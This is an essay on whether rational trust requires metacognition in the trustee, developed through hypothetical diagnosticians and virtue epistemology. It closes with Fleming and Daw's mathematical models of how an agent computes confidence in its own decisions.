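# Metacognition as a condition of rational trust in an agent

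## Trust, reliance and what a trustor needs to know

The epistemology of trust is the branch of philosophy that studies when a person has good reason to trust someone or something. Much of its literature concerns the skill and motives of the trusted party. In *A Metacognitive Approach to Trust and a Case Study*, Muntean (2019) argued for metacognition as a further requirement. Metacognition is an agent's monitoring and control of its own cognitive processes, such as noticing that an answer may be wrong and going back to check it.

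Two hypothetical diagnosticians, Reid and Cole, read the same kind of scan, and each is right in 84% of cases. Reid marks the cases she is unsure of, while Cole sounds equally sure of all of his. In 100 cases, Reid marks 20, and 12 of her 16 errors are among them. Her unmarked diagnoses are therefore right 76 times in 80 (95%), and her marked ones only 8 times in 20. If a hospital passes her marked scans to a colleague who reads them correctly, 4 errors remain instead of 16. If it passes on 20 of Cole's scans, it has to pick them at random, and on average it will catch about three of his errors.

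Reid's and Cole's task records (their past answers, and whether those answers were right) give no reason to trust one more than the other. Reid's marks do seem to give a reason to trust Reid more, at least to anyone who can act on them. If no second opinion is available and every patient must be treated at once, 16 patients in 100 get the wrong treatment whichever doctor reads the scans. The case for trusting Reid more therefore depends on what the trustor can do with her doubts.

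### Trust and mere reliance

Trust here is a relation between a trustor, a trustee and a task. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a neighbour you trust to water a plant but not to look after your daughter. The diagnosticians' case plainly involves a task, though some philosophers think trust without a particular task is more basic, since an infant trusts its mother with no task in mind.

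According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trusting people means being vulnerable to them and relying on them to be both competent at the task and willing to do it. Reliance alone means acting on the expectation that something will perform, with no further attitude towards it, as people do with chairs, alarm clocks and the weather. Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what that factor is.

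The moral philosopher Annette Baier argues in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on the other person's goodwill, and that the possibility of betrayal marks this difference. Her example is Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits and not on his goodwill towards them. Two well-known difficulties with this account are that people trust strangers without presuming much goodwill, and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

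In 1996, Karen Jones argued that trust requires optimism about the trustee. On her view, you trust a neighbour to return your garden tools only if you feel optimistic that she will, whether or not you also believe it. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her remark that such optimism "restricts the inferences we will make about the likely actions of another", which is why a trusting person is easy to fool. That seems true to life, but a feeling that filters the evidence cannot also be used to show that the evidence is good enough, so it is hard to base the rationality of trust on optimism. Muntean works instead with a belief about what the trustee will be able to do.

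Katherine Hawley based her account of trust on commitment instead of goodwill or optimism. You may trust a person to look after a vase, but you only rely on a shelf to hold it. It would be odd to feel betrayed if the shelf gave way, because a shelf can't make commitments. In her other example, one colleague always brings too much lunch and another eats the leftovers, which is reliance. If they come to plan their lunches together and the first then brings nothing, the second may reasonably expect an apology.

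Relying on someone and believing that they have a commitment is not enough for trust either. Tallant (2022), in *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, describes a woman, Elizabeth, who has ordered food for an important dinner and then learns that the company, though sincere, has a dire record of late delivery. She has no time to make other plans, so she is still relying on the company, and she still believes that it has a commitment to deliver. But she no longer trusts it, because she no longer believes that it is competent.

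None of these accounts distinguishes Reid from Cole. Both doctors can have the same goodwill and the same commitment to their patients, a patient can feel optimistic about either, and either could betray a patient. If we should trust one more than the other, the reason must be a difference in competence, in a part of it that a count of right answers does not measure. Baier mentions this part in passing when she writes that, in asking strangers for directions in a foreign city, we trust them to direct us correctly or else to tell us that they do not know. A stranger can tell us this only if he can recognise when he does not know. A stranger who is wrong without suspecting it will misdirect the traveller, however much goodwill he has.

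A trustor who watches the trustee too closely has stopped trusting. In the Internet Encyclopedia's example, someone trusts a friend to drive straight home and then secretly follows the car the whole way. A hospital that has a colleague re-read all of Cole's scans is in much the same position. With Reid, it can have 20 scans re-read and leave the other 80 to her judgement, so her checks on herself replace some of the hospital's own checking.

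### Good reasons and good outcomes

Trust is rational, in the sense used here, when the trustor has good enough reasons for it, whether or not it turns out well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws this distinction by calling trust justified when, for example, it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when the trustee is trustworthy. Either can occur without the other. In *Trust and Trustworthiness*, Carter imagines a naive visitor to a village of tricksters who happens to trust the one honest person there. The trust succeeds because the villager does what the visitor trusted her to do, but the visitor showed no skill in trusting her and had no good reason to. In the opposite case, a patient rationally trusts a surgeon chosen after careful inquiry, but by bad luck the surgeon makes the first serious mistake of her career.

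The reasons in question are reasons to think the trustee will do the task. Parents sometimes lend the family car to a teenager who may well misuse it, hoping that the trust itself will make him more responsible. This can be wise, but their reason is the effect they hope for rather than evidence that he will drive carefully.

Baier required fairly little evidence of goodwill for trust to be reasonable. The trustor needs good grounds for confidence in it, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. The same default seems unlikely to work for specialised skill, since nobody lets a stranger read a scan merely because there is no evidence that he can't. It is less clear whether a trustor may simply presume that an adult professional knows the limits of her own knowledge, or needs positive evidence that she does.

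### Accuracy, confidence and the two levels

Accuracy is how often an agent's decisions are correct. Confidence is the agent's estimate of the probability that a given decision is correct. Reid and Cole have the same accuracy. Reid's stated confidence varies from case to case, falling mostly in the cases she gets wrong.

Confidence is standardly defined as a probability of being correct, but Proust (2025), in *Metacognition*, notes a rival view on which it tracks self-consistency, or how reliably the agent would give the same answer again. Consistency and correctness usually go together, but an agent that makes the same mistake every time would be consistent, and therefore confident, while being wrong. If the rival view is right, a trustor should be most careful with confident answers in areas where the trustee has a settled wrong idea.

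Muntean takes his account of metacognition from the psychologist Thomas Nelson. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide cognitive processes into two levels. The object level carries out tasks such as recalling a name or classifying a scan, and the meta level contains a model of the object level. In monitoring, information flows up from the object level and updates the model. In control, information flows down, and the meta level starts, continues or stops an activity at the object level. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. The object level has no model of the meta level.

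For Reid, the object level is whatever turns the image into a diagnosis. At the meta level, she notices, for example, that this diagnosis came slowly or that she has misread similar shadows before, and this leads her to mark the scan or look again. Nelson and Narens also describe a mechanism with monitoring but no control. A doctor with such a mechanism would feel doubts but issue the same diagnoses, in the same assured tone as Cole. Her patients would gain nothing from her self-knowledge, so a trustor needs the trustee's metacognition to affect the trustee's behaviour.

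Metacognition also has to be accurate, and often it is not. In an experiment by Nelson and Leonesio that Nelson and Narens report, students had as long as they liked to study each item on a list and were to continue until they were certain they would recall it. They later recalled 49% of the items. The students monitored their own learning and used the result to decide when to stop, but they stopped far too early. Metacognition is therefore a matter of degree, and requiring only that a trustee have some of it is a very weak condition.

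Proust describes a dispute among psychologists about how sophisticated metacognition is. Some count an agent as metacognitive only if it forms a judgement about its own uncertainty, while others think a feeling of uncertainty can be enough. By this more generous standard, even toddlers qualify. In one study, 20-month-olds turned to a caregiver for help when they could not remember where a toy was. Nearly all human trustees will meet the more generous standard. The stricter view would make metacognition rarer and the requirement on trust more demanding.

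### Three conditions inside one thesis

Muntean argues that a person trusts an agent rationally only if the agent can evaluate its own thinking, which includes estimating how likely it is to be right and detecting its errors. The person must also have grounds to believe that the agent can do this.

He goes on to express the idea as a comparison of probabilities, but even in plain words it contains three claims that need different arguments. The possession condition is that rational trust requires the trustee to have metacognition. The knowledge condition is that the trustor must have grounds to believe that the trustee has it. The inspection condition is that those grounds must include evidence about the trustee's internal processes, because behaviour alone is not enough.

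Muntean's account of trust is sometimes about the trustee and sometimes about the trustor's evidence. He writes that "H trusts A iff A has some internal dispositions as competences", where H is the trustor and A the trustee, but also that trust is rational if there are enough reasons to believe that the trustee acts rationally. He comes closest to the inspection condition when he calls his position internalist and asks how much H needs to know about A, but he never specifies that the evidence must come from inside A.

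The example of the diagnosticians helps to distinguish the possession condition from the knowledge condition. A new patient might know nothing about Reid except her 84% record. Reid has metacognition, so the possession condition holds. But the patient has no particular reason to think Reid has it, so the knowledge condition fails unless patients may presume that doctors in general have metacognition.

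Suppose that an assistant has been secretly adding marks to Cole's reports, and that the assistant is good at guessing where Cole goes wrong. Patients who study those reports will have good reason to believe, falsely, that Cole knows his own limits. If rational trust is trust for good enough reasons, theirs may well be rational, even though the possession condition fails. This seems to count against the possession condition as a strict requirement on rationality. The most charitable repair is probably to make possession a requirement on well-grounded trust, and to say that a rational trustor must have reason to believe the condition is met. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, similarly distinguish a machine's actual trustworthiness from the trustworthiness that people perceive in it.

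The inspection condition is the easiest of these to resist. Suppose a head of department has kept all of Reid's reports for five years and compared her marks with the biopsy results. Each year, the errors cluster where Reid made marks. The head of department doesn't know how Reid does it. Reid may notice a hesitation or compare each scan with old cases from memory. The head of department can still conclude from the reports and biopsies alone that Reid deserves more trust than Cole because Reid can tell when she is likely to be wrong. Giving that reason accepts the possession condition, while relying only on the reports and biopsies denies the inspection condition. The knowledge condition also holds, since five years of marks that match the errors are surely grounds of some kind.

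A defender of inspection will answer that Reid might simply be marking every blurred scan. Her errors would cluster under the marks because blurred scans are harder to read, but she would be evaluating the image rather than her own thinking. If the hospital bought a sharper scanner, the marks would disappear, while any errors unrelated to blur would remain. The head of department could test for this without inspecting Reid's thinking, by giving her clear scans of conditions she tends to confuse and seeing whether she marks them.

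## Second-order competence, and whether it belongs to the trustor or the trustee

Muntean supports his metacognitive requirement with virtue epistemology, an approach that explains knowledge by the abilities of the person who has it. Ernest Sosa developed the best-known two-level version, and J. Adam Carter extended it from belief to trust. Muntean draws on both but changes whose ability is in question. Virtue epistemology supports the possession condition only if that change is legitimate.

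### Competence and aptness

For Sosa, a competence is a disposition to perform well in some domain, and how well depends on the domain. J. Adam Carter (2019), in *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust*, points out that a competent baseball hitter may need to hit the ball safely only about 30% of the time, while someone who falls off a bicycle on more than half of her rides can't ride one.

A complete competence has three parts, which Sosa calls seat, shape and situation. In driving, the seat is the skill in the driver's brain, nervous system and body, which she keeps when she is asleep or drunk. Her shape is right if she is awake, sober and alert, and her situation is right if the road surface and lighting are good enough. To find out whether someone has the underlying skill, we ask how reliably she would perform in the right shape and situation. After thirty hours awake, Reid still has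 her skill at reading scans, but a patient would be unwise to depend on it.

A performance is apt when it succeeds because of the performer's competence. Carter and McKenna use the example of Diana, a skilled archer, in *Sosa versus Kornblith on Grades of Knowledge*. Suppose she shoots skilfully, but one gust of wind blows her arrow off course and another blows it back, so that it hits the target. The shot is not apt, because her skill doesn't explain the hit.

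Sosa treats beliefs as performances that aim at truth. He calls a belief apt if it is true because of the believer's competence, and he calls apt belief animal knowledge. Reflective knowledge also requires some view of one's own belief and of how reliable its source is. In 1991 Sosa described this as understanding how the belief came about and how it fits with one's other beliefs. By 2007 he required a competent judgement that the belief was apt, and from about 2010 he also required that this judgement guide the belief. He calls any performance that meets the strictest standard "fully apt".

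His basketball player shoots from inside the range where he is reliable, but he doesn't know where that range ends and might easily have shot from beyond it. His shot is apt because he scores through skill, but it isn't fully apt. For that, a competent judgement that he was close enough would have to guide the shot. Second-order competence is the reliable ability to judge whether one's own performance is likely to succeed through skill.

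Second-order competence is easier to lose than the skill it monitors. In a well-known example, Barney looks at a real barn and correctly believes that it is a barn, but most of the barn-like objects nearby are only façades. Sosa says that Barney has animal knowledge, because his eyesight worked properly, but not reflective knowledge, because a façade would have looked the same to him. Similarly, suppose that Reid's scanner is working today but could easily have developed a fault that produces misleading images that look normal. Her correct readings are still apt. But she could not have noticed the fault and would have had no reason to mark the bad images, so her marks protect patients only from failures that show her some sign.

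### Trust as a performance

Carter argues that trusting is also a performance, and that its aim is for the trustee to take care of things as entrusted. Trust is successful if the trustee does so, and competent if it comes from a disposition to trust successfully often enough in suitable conditions. In these conditions, the trustor is of normal mind and nobody has tricked or coerced her into trusting. The risk is also within normal bounds, as are the effort and skill that the task demands of the trustee.

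Trust can be successful and competent without being apt. Inspector Pazzi, who is hunting an art thief, relies on Dr. Fell, a museum curator who he knows has always been trustworthy. But the thief is Fell's lover, and Fell flips a coin to decide whether to betray Pazzi, which lands in Pazzi's favour. Pazzi chose his helper sensibly, but his trust isn't apt because it succeeded through the luck of the coin flip.

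Carter's Mr. X parallels the basketball player. He has read *The Art of the Deal* and several books by Tony Robbins, and he overestimates his influence over people. He gives Mrs. Y information that she would gain little by passing on, and she keeps it to herself. Carter allows that this trust may be apt. But Mr. X would just as easily have given her information she could gain a lot by passing on, and he is not a reliable judge of whom to trust when the stakes are that high.

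Carter reserves his highest grade, convictive trust, for apt trust that results from what he calls "the truster's (second-order) assessment of risk". Assessing the risk well is not enough if the trust doesn't depend on the assessment. For example, Sherlock competently judges that it is safe to trust Mrs. Hudson with an important task, but then, out of boredom, flips a coin to decide whether to trust her. Even if he ends up trusting her, his trust isn't convictive, because it results from the coin flip rather than from his sound assessment.

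The assessment is mainly about the trustor. Carter is responding to the puzzle that checking on people seems both to improve trust and to destroy it, as when a parent watches the babysitter all evening through a hidden camera. He answers that the reflection in convictive trust is mainly about "one's own competence and the conditions of its exercise". The parent can ask herself, without using the camera, whether she is a good judge of babysitters or whether she was too tired to judge this one.

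In his later book, *A Telic Theory of Trust*, Carter defines trust as an attempt, made by relying on someone, to have things taken care of as entrusted. ("Telic" means directed at an aim.) He separates implicit trust, which aims only at success, from deliberative trust, in which the trustor aims to trust if and only if the trust would be apt. He also revises his account of the risks a trustor may ignore. In 2019 he held that a lender could take for granted that the world's banking systems would not crash before the borrower repaid, since the ordinary conditions for repaying a loan already include working banks. In the book, a trustor may ignore a risk if no rule that sustains cooperation would guard against it. For example, a patient could ignore the chance that a freak computer fault will alter her prescription. With both revisions, the trustor is still the one who assesses the risk.

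Carter comes closest to a second-order demand on the trustee in *Trust and Trustworthiness*, which applies the standards of success, competence and aptness to both parties. A borrower who enters the right bank details, but whose payment arrives only because one electronic glitch corrects another, has responded to trust competently but not aptly. Carter adds that anyone who wants a stricter standard could require full aptness on both sides, but he doesn't adopt that standard. It would in any case measure how well the cooperation went, and a trustor can be rational even if the cooperation falls short of the ideal.

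### Muntean's change of subject

Muntean presents Carter's condition as a condition on the trustee. In his version, "A's second-order assessment of risk in making a decision" guides H's trust. He also applies the phrases "proper shape" and "properly situated" to A, although Carter uses them to define the trustor's competence.

The change is easy to miss because Muntean quotes Sosa's general definition of full aptness, which applies to any performance and requires the performer to judge the risk. Carter applies it to trusting, so the trustor must judge the risk, while Muntean applies it to the task that A performs, so A must judge it. Both are legitimate uses of Sosa, but they give different conditions, and a trust relationship can meet either without the other.

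Suppose Mrs. Y knows exactly which secrets she would be tempted to sell. She then has the self-knowledge that Muntean requires of a trustee, but Mr. X doesn't know this, and his trust in her is as reckless as before. Now suppose Cole reads chest scans well and wrist scans badly, and doesn't notice the difference. His head of department knows it from his record, and has checked that the record is long enough to judge by, so she gives him only chest scans. Her trust can be convictive in Carter's sense even though Cole doesn't know where his reliable range ends, because she keeps him inside it.

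Muntean gives no argument for moving the requirement from H to A. Carter's account therefore doesn't support the possession condition without a further premise.

### What would justify the change

One way to fill the gap is to claim that the trustor needs the trustee's help in judging the risk. The argument would then run:

1. H's trust in A is rational only if H has competently judged the risk of trusting A.
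2. H can judge that risk competently only if A signals when A is likely to fail.
3. A can give such signals reliably only if A monitors its own performance.
4. So H's trust in A is rational only if A has metacognition.

The opening premise is stronger than anything in Carter. He treats the second-order assessment as a mark of the best trust, but he also counts merely apt trust as an achievement. A patient who follows a well-qualified doctor's advice without ever questioning her own ability to judge doctors seems rational enough. The premise would be more plausible if it required only some good grounds for thinking the risk acceptable.

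The argument depends mostly on the claim about signals. Karen Jones, whom Carter quotes on what she calls rich trustworthiness, gives that claim some support. She wrote in 2012 that when we try to make people more trustworthy, we often want them to know where their competence ends and to let others know it too. Reid can do both. But Jones was describing something we want from people in general, which she distinguished from being trustworthy about a particular task. Her remarks give a reason to value signals from the trustee, but they don't show that signals are necessary.

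Rational trust does not always require a signal from the trustee. Cole's head of department judged the risk from his record, without any signal from him. Trustors can also consider what is at stake and what the trustee would gain by letting them down. But none of this helps when the risk varies from case to case in a way that only the trustee can detect. Suppose a hospital will act on a diagnosis without a second opinion only if it is at least 90% likely to be correct. If all the hospital knows about Cole is that he is right in 84% of cases, it needs a second opinion on all of his diagnoses. It can act on Reid's 80 unmarked diagnoses without one, because 95% of them are right. If the hospital required only 80%, it could act on all of Cole's diagnoses even though he doesn't signal which are doubtful.

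The claim that signals require self-monitoring also has exceptions, such as the case of the assistant who secretly marks Cole's reports. If the marks were good enough, a hospital that knew about the arrangement could rationally trust Cole and the assistant together.

The babysitter example suggests a better reason for making the trustee responsible for the monitoring. If the work needs watching, but the trustor can't watch it without ceasing to trust, and nobody else is there, the trustee has to do it. This reason is strongest for hard tasks that people do alone, where errors do serious harm and the worker can still catch some of them. Surgery is often such a task, but watering plants isn't, and it would be odd to call someone irrational for trusting a neighbour to do it without ever having wondered whether the neighbour could detect his own mistakes. So I expect rational trust to require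 at most that the trustee have this ability, and only for certain tasks.

### Kornblith's objection

Hilary Kornblith's objection to Sosa in *On Reflection* (2012) applies even to a limited requirement. We want a second-order check because first-order thinking can go wrong, but the check is also fallible. If fallibility is a reason to require a check on Reid's readings, it is equally a reason to require a check on her marks, then a check on that check, and so on without end. If we stop at her marks because they are reliable, then we wanted reliability all along and could have asked for a doctor who makes fewer mistakes.

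Kornblith also doubts that reflection works very well. Carter and McKenna report his evidence that the colours of campaign materials influence how trustworthy people think politicians are. People who reflect on such judgements tend to rationalise them and miss the real cause, so reflection becomes, in his words, "an exercise in self-congratulation". Carter and McKenna think he exaggerates. They cite experiments collected by Declan Smithies, including one in which putting a problem into words helped people solve it, and conclude that the question is still open.

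Sosa can stop the regress at the second level because, on his view, the second-order judgement only has to be apt, and nothing at a third level has to endorse it. The judgement need not be conscious, since a person can competently take it for granted that conditions are normal. Kornblith complains that this makes reflective knowledge "just animal knowledge twice over". Sosa's later guidance requirement is an answer to that complaint, because the second-order judgement now affects which shots the player takes and which beliefs the thinker forms.

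Sosa also holds that an agent deserves more credit for success under its own guidance than for success without it. Kornblith replies with an imagined agent that is perfectly reliable and never reflects, and asks what it lacks. Carter and McKenna answer that it would lack truths about its own beliefs, and perhaps understanding. That may be a real loss to the agent, but hardly to the people who trust it. If a doctor were never wrong, her doubts would be of no use to her patients. Trustors therefore have an interest in a trustee's metacognition only if the trustee makes mistakes.

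Kornblith also asks why reflection should rank above consulting other people. Perrine (2014), in *Against Kornblith Against Reflective Knowledge*, defends Sosa's distinction, partly by arguing that reflection is a different kind of skill from perception. But so is consulting others, as Carter and McKenna point out. Sosa's own answer is that we have to weigh what others tell us by reflecting on it. A hospital has a more practical reason to value self-monitoring, since it can't get a second opinion on every scan.

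Both sides' arguments can be tested on an agent whose self-monitoring is worse than its first-order skill. Lund, a third diagnostician, decides whether each scan shows a tumour, and like the others she is right in 84 cases out of 100. When she judges whether one of her readings is correct, she is right only 75% of the time, both for correct readings and for incorrect ones. She therefore marks 12 of her 16 errors as wrong, but also 21 of her 84 correct readings.

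If the hospital sends Lund's 33 marked scans to a colleague who reads them correctly, 4 errors remain. If it sends 33 of Cole's scans, chosen at random, about 11 remain. Lund's marks are useful even though they are less reliable than her readings, and the hospital can show this by comparing the marks with biopsy results. It doesn't need Lund to have a further faculty that monitors her monitoring, so there is no regress.

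Kornblith is right that this is still a demand for reliability, but the reliability is in telling correct readings from errors. Cole in effect judges that all his readings are correct. That judgement is right 84% of the time, compared with 75% for Lund's, but it is useless to the hospital because it never identifies an error.

The result changes if Lund reverses her diagnosis whenever she doubts it, without consulting anyone. She then corrects 12 errors but spoils 21 correct readings, and her accuracy falls from 84% to 75%. Cases like this are behind Kornblith's argument that aiming at reflective knowledge can make us lose animal knowledge. Carter and McKenna reply that worthwhile aims often conflict, which is true but doesn't help the 21 patients whose correct diagnoses she reversed. Sosa can give a better reply, since the reliability that a competence requires varies with the domain. Lund's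 self-monitoring is reliable enough for deciding when to ask for help but not for deciding when to overrule herself. Muntean wants a trustee to report its confidence and also to correct itself. The hospital should welcome Lund's reports but stop her from making the corrections on her own.

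## How an agent can compute confidence in its own decisions

Reid and Lund can both identify some of their own misreadings, but it isn't obvious how anyone could. If Reid has already used everything she can see in a scan to reach her diagnosis, she seems to have nothing left to check it with. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares three mathematical models of how an agent could compute confidence in its decisions. The models differ in how much the evidence behind the agent's confidence overlaps with the evidence behind its decision, and this overlap determines which errors the agent can find.

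### Confidence as a probability

All three models treat confidence as a Bayesian probability, a degree of belief that an agent updates as evidence comes in. Meyniel, Sigman and Mainen (2015) defend this definition in *Confidence as Bayesian Probability* and add that confidence is always confidence in something. They note that people often don't say what the confidence is in, which probably adds to confusion about the concept.

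Confidence in a decision is different from certainty about the world. Suppose Reid measures a lump at 14 mm, and her uncertainty about its size is a standard deviation of 2 mm. If the hospital operates on lumps over 10 mm, she can be about 98% confident in deciding that this one qualifies. If the limit is 13 mm, she can be only about 69% confident. Her uncertainty about the size is the same in both cases, but the second decision is much more likely to be wrong.

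Meyniel and colleagues use "distributional confidence" for the whole range of possible sizes and their probabilities, and "summary confidence" for a single number computed from that range. The natural summary is the precision (one divided by the variance) for a measurement, and the probability of the more likely option for a choice between two. A patient who hears "69%" has only a summary and needs to know what the number measures.

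In a common test of metacognition in animals, an animal may decline to answer and take a small but certain reward. Fleming (2023) points out in *Metacognition and Confidence* that this test can't show whether a monkey that declines has judged that its answer would probably be wrong or has only registered that the stimulus was unclear. The same doubt arose about Reid, who might have been marking every blurred scan without evaluating her own thinking.

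Fleming and Daw define confidence, z, as follows:

z = P(a = d | X, a, model)

Here d is the true state of the world, a is the agent's action, and X stands for the agent's internal states. The model is the agent's assumptions about how states of the world produce its internal states, including how noisy that process is. Let d = 1 if a scan shows a tumour and d = −1 if it doesn't. If Reid reports a tumour (a = 1), z is the probability that there is one, given her internal states and her assumptions about herself.

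This definition explains why Lund shouldn't have reversed her own diagnoses. When there are only two possible answers, reversing one helps only if z is below 0.5. Lund's marked readings are right 21 times in 33, so her confidence in them should be about 64%, which is too high to justify reversing them. Reid's marked readings are right only 8 times in 20. If Reid's scans also have only two possible answers, reversing all 20 would raise her accuracy from 84% to 88%.

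### One variable for the choice and the confidence

In the first-order model, a single internal variable drives both the decision and the confidence. Fleming and Daw call it X_act and draw it from a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the true state:

X_act ~ N(d, σ²)

The agent reports a tumour if X_act is above zero, and no tumour otherwise. The noise, σ, determines how often it is right. With σ = 1 it is right 84% of the time, like the three diagnosticians. If tumours and healthy scans are equally common, Bayes' rule gives:

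P(d = 1 | X_act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2X_act / σ²))

Suppose a scan shows no tumour, but noise pushes X_act up to 0.5, so the agent wrongly reports one. That value is 0.5 from the centre of the "tumour" curve and 1.5 from the centre of the "no tumour" curve. The heights of the two curves at that point are 0.352 and 0.130, so the agent's confidence is 0.352 / (0.352 + 0.130), or 73%. If X_act had been 0.05, its confidence would have been only 52%.

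A first-order agent's confidence in its answer can never fall below 50%. For that to happen, X_act would have to favour the other answer, and then the agent would have given that one. So the agent can be unsure, but it can't detect an error in Fleming and Daw's sense, which means concluding that it has probably made a mistake.

The agent's low confidence still helps identify its errors. With σ = 1, it makes about 16 errors in 100 readings. About 8 of these fall among the 20 readings with X_act closest to zero, compared with about 3 in 20 readings picked at random. This is enough for some second-order competence in Sosa's sense, despite the model's name. Fleming would also count it as a simple kind of metacognition, because whether the confidence is correct depends on what the agent itself decided. An agent can therefore meet the possession condition fairly easily, with only one internal variable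 and a sensible way of turning it into a probability.

If Reid's scans have two possible answers, some of her evidence about her errors must have played no part in her diagnoses. A first-order agent can't use such evidence. If her marks depended only on the variable behind her diagnoses, and she made the best use of it, at least half of her marked diagnoses would be right on average, but 12 of the 20 are wrong.

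An agent can seem to detect its errors without doing so. In many experiments, as the stimulus gets clearer, people become more confident when they are right and less confident when they are wrong. A first-order agent shows the same pattern. When a scan is clear, noise rarely pushes X_act to the wrong side of zero, and when it does, X_act usually lands close to zero. The agent therefore has low confidence in its few errors on clear scans, even though it hasn't detected them. Fleming and Daw found this pattern in simulations of all three models, so it doesn't show which kind of agent someone is dealing with.

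### Evidence that arrives after the choice

In the post-decisional model, the agent goes on gathering evidence after it has answered:

X_conf = X_act + X_new

The agent computes its confidence from X_conf, the sum of X_act and X_new, where X_new is a further sample from the same distribution as X_act. Suppose X_act is again 0.5 and the agent reports a tumour, but X_new is then −1.2. X_conf is therefore −0.7. With σ = 1, the probability of a tumour falls to 20%, and the agent can tell that it has probably made a mistake.

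An agent can get further evidence about a decision without looking again. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) describes an experiment by Resulaj and colleagues in which people watched moving dots and pushed a handle towards a target on the left or right to show which way the dots were going. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved, but people sometimes changed direction on the way, more often from the wrong target to the correct one than the reverse. They must have been using information that had reached their eyes before they moved but had not yet affected the choice.

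We should expect this asymmetry, because further evidence usually counts against a wrong choice and in favour of a correct one. The psychologist Patrick Rabbitt compared the process to a committee that acts before all the votes are in and discovers its mistake when the rest arrive. A hospital that accepts Reid's first answer and immediately moves on to the next scan may lose some of her corrections.

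In this model, the agent learns nothing new from knowing which answer it gave, because X_conf already contains everything in X_act. This holds only if the agent forgets nothing. If Reid remembers reporting a tumour but has forgotten part of what she saw, her report is evidence about what she has forgotten.

### A separate but correlated variable

The second-order model covers such cases. X_act drives the decision and X_conf informs the confidence, and neither has to contain the other. Both come from normal distributions centred on d, with noise σ_act and σ_conf and a correlation ρ between them. Their covariance matrix is:

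Σ = [ σ_act², ρσ_actσ_conf ; ρσ_actσ_conf, σ_conf² ]

The correlation ρ is high if the noise that distorts the decision usually distorts the confidence too. If ρ = 1 and the two noise levels are equal, the variables are identical and the model reduces to the first-order model.

When the agent judges its decision, it has X_conf and knows which answer it gave, but it has no direct access to X_act. It has to work backwards:

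P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(d | X_conf) × P(a | X_conf, d)

The first factor is what X_conf indicates about the scan, and the second is how likely the agent was to give this answer if d were the truth. To find the second factor, the agent considers all the values X_act might have had. Fleming and Daw show that, for a given X_conf and d, these values follow a normal distribution with mean d + ρ(σ_act/σ_conf)(X_conf − d) and variance (1 − ρ²)σ_act².

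Suppose both noise levels are 1 and ρ is 0.6. The scan shows no tumour, the agent has reported one, and X_conf is −1.

1. On X_conf alone, the probability of a tumour is 0.119, and the probability of no tumour is 0.881.
2. If there were a tumour, X_act would have a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so the agent would report a tumour with probability 0.401. If there were none, the mean would be −1 and the probability 0.106.
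3. Multiplying gives 0.119 × 0.401 = 0.048 for a tumour and 0.881 × 0.106 = 0.093 for no tumour.
4. The agent's confidence in its report is 0.048 / (0.048 + 0.093), or 34%.

The agent has detected its error, but knowing its own answer has raised the probability of a tumour from 12% to 34%. If X_conf had been −0.5, the same calculation would have raised it from 27% to 51%, and the agent would have missed its error. If X_conf had been zero, which favours neither answer, the agent would still have been 69% confident in its answer.

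Here it is rational for the agent to become more confident in an answer after giving it, because the answer carries information from X_act that X_conf lacks. For the same reason, a patient becomes more inclined to believe they have a tumour when a doctor with a good record reports one. The effect shrinks as ρ rises, because the answer then adds less to what the agent already knows.

This predicts that someone's confidence will depend on whether we ask for it before or after they answer. Before answering, an agent with X_conf at −1 expects to report no tumour and is 88% confident of being right. After answering, it is 92% confident if it reported no tumour and 34% confident if it reported one. Its confidence falls to about 84% on average but separates correct answers from errors better than before.

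Fleming and Daw cite an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues whose results fit their account. Participants studied an anagram, saw a word, and had to decide whether it was the solution. Confidence ratings made after the decision distinguished correct answers from errors better than ratings made beforehand. They were also lower overall, but not significantly. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two further experiments in which people again evaluated their decisions better when they could use information about their own response, though overall confidence fell in only one of them.

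The evidence that people evaluate themselves better after answering therefore seems fairly good, while the predicted fall in confidence is less certain. Neither result is decisive. People who rate their confidence after answering may also have had longer to think, and the extra time would help a post-decisional agent too.

### Why a closer link can hide more errors

In the second-order model, an agent detects fewer of its own errors when its confidence is more closely tied to the process behind its decisions (a higher ρ). With both noise levels at 1, the equations imply that the agent detects about 57% of its errors when ρ is 0, 30% when ρ is 0.6, 13% when ρ is 0.9, and none when ρ is 1. Its accuracy stays at 84% throughout, because accuracy depends only on σ_act.

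The agent detects an error only when X_conf is clearly on the other side of zero from X_act. When X_act and X_conf are highly correlated, whatever pushed X_act to the wrong side has usually pushed X_conf there too. Less noise in X_conf makes errors easier to detect, because X_conf is then more often on the correct side.

A rival model of confidence in memory, by Jang, Wallsten and Huber, also uses two correlated samples, but the agent compares the second sample with fixed cut-offs instead of using it to infer what happened in the first. This model makes the opposite prediction, that a higher correlation ties confidence more closely to performance and improves self-evaluation. Fleming and Daw suggest that experiments could decide between the two models.

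With ρ at 0 and both noise levels at 1, the 20 readings in which the second-order agent is least confident contain about 12 of its 16 errors, which matches Reid's figures. Her marks are what we would expect if she had a second, independent impression of each scan that was as good as the first, although other combinations of noise and correlation would also fit.

But if Reid has a second impression that good, she ought to use it in her diagnoses. An agent that averaged the two impressions before answering would be right about 92% of the time. If it then passed its 20 least certain scans to a colleague who read them correctly, about 2 errors would remain, compared with 4 for Reid. The hospital should prefer this agent, even though it would be first-order and could never detect an error. Kornblith's complaint that we could have asked for a doctor who makes fewer mistakes is therefore partly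 justified here. Error detection is valuable when evidence can't affect the decision, for example because it arrives too late. When the agent could have used the evidence in time, its skill at catching errors partly reflects how badly it decided.

### Judging oneself and judging someone else

Fleming and Daw introduce the second-order model with two people. An Actor makes the decisions. A Confidence-rater has her own view of the stimulus, sees the Actor's answer, and estimates the probability that it is correct. Fleming and Daw then apply the same equations to one person and call self-evaluation "computationally equivalent to inferring the performance of another actor."

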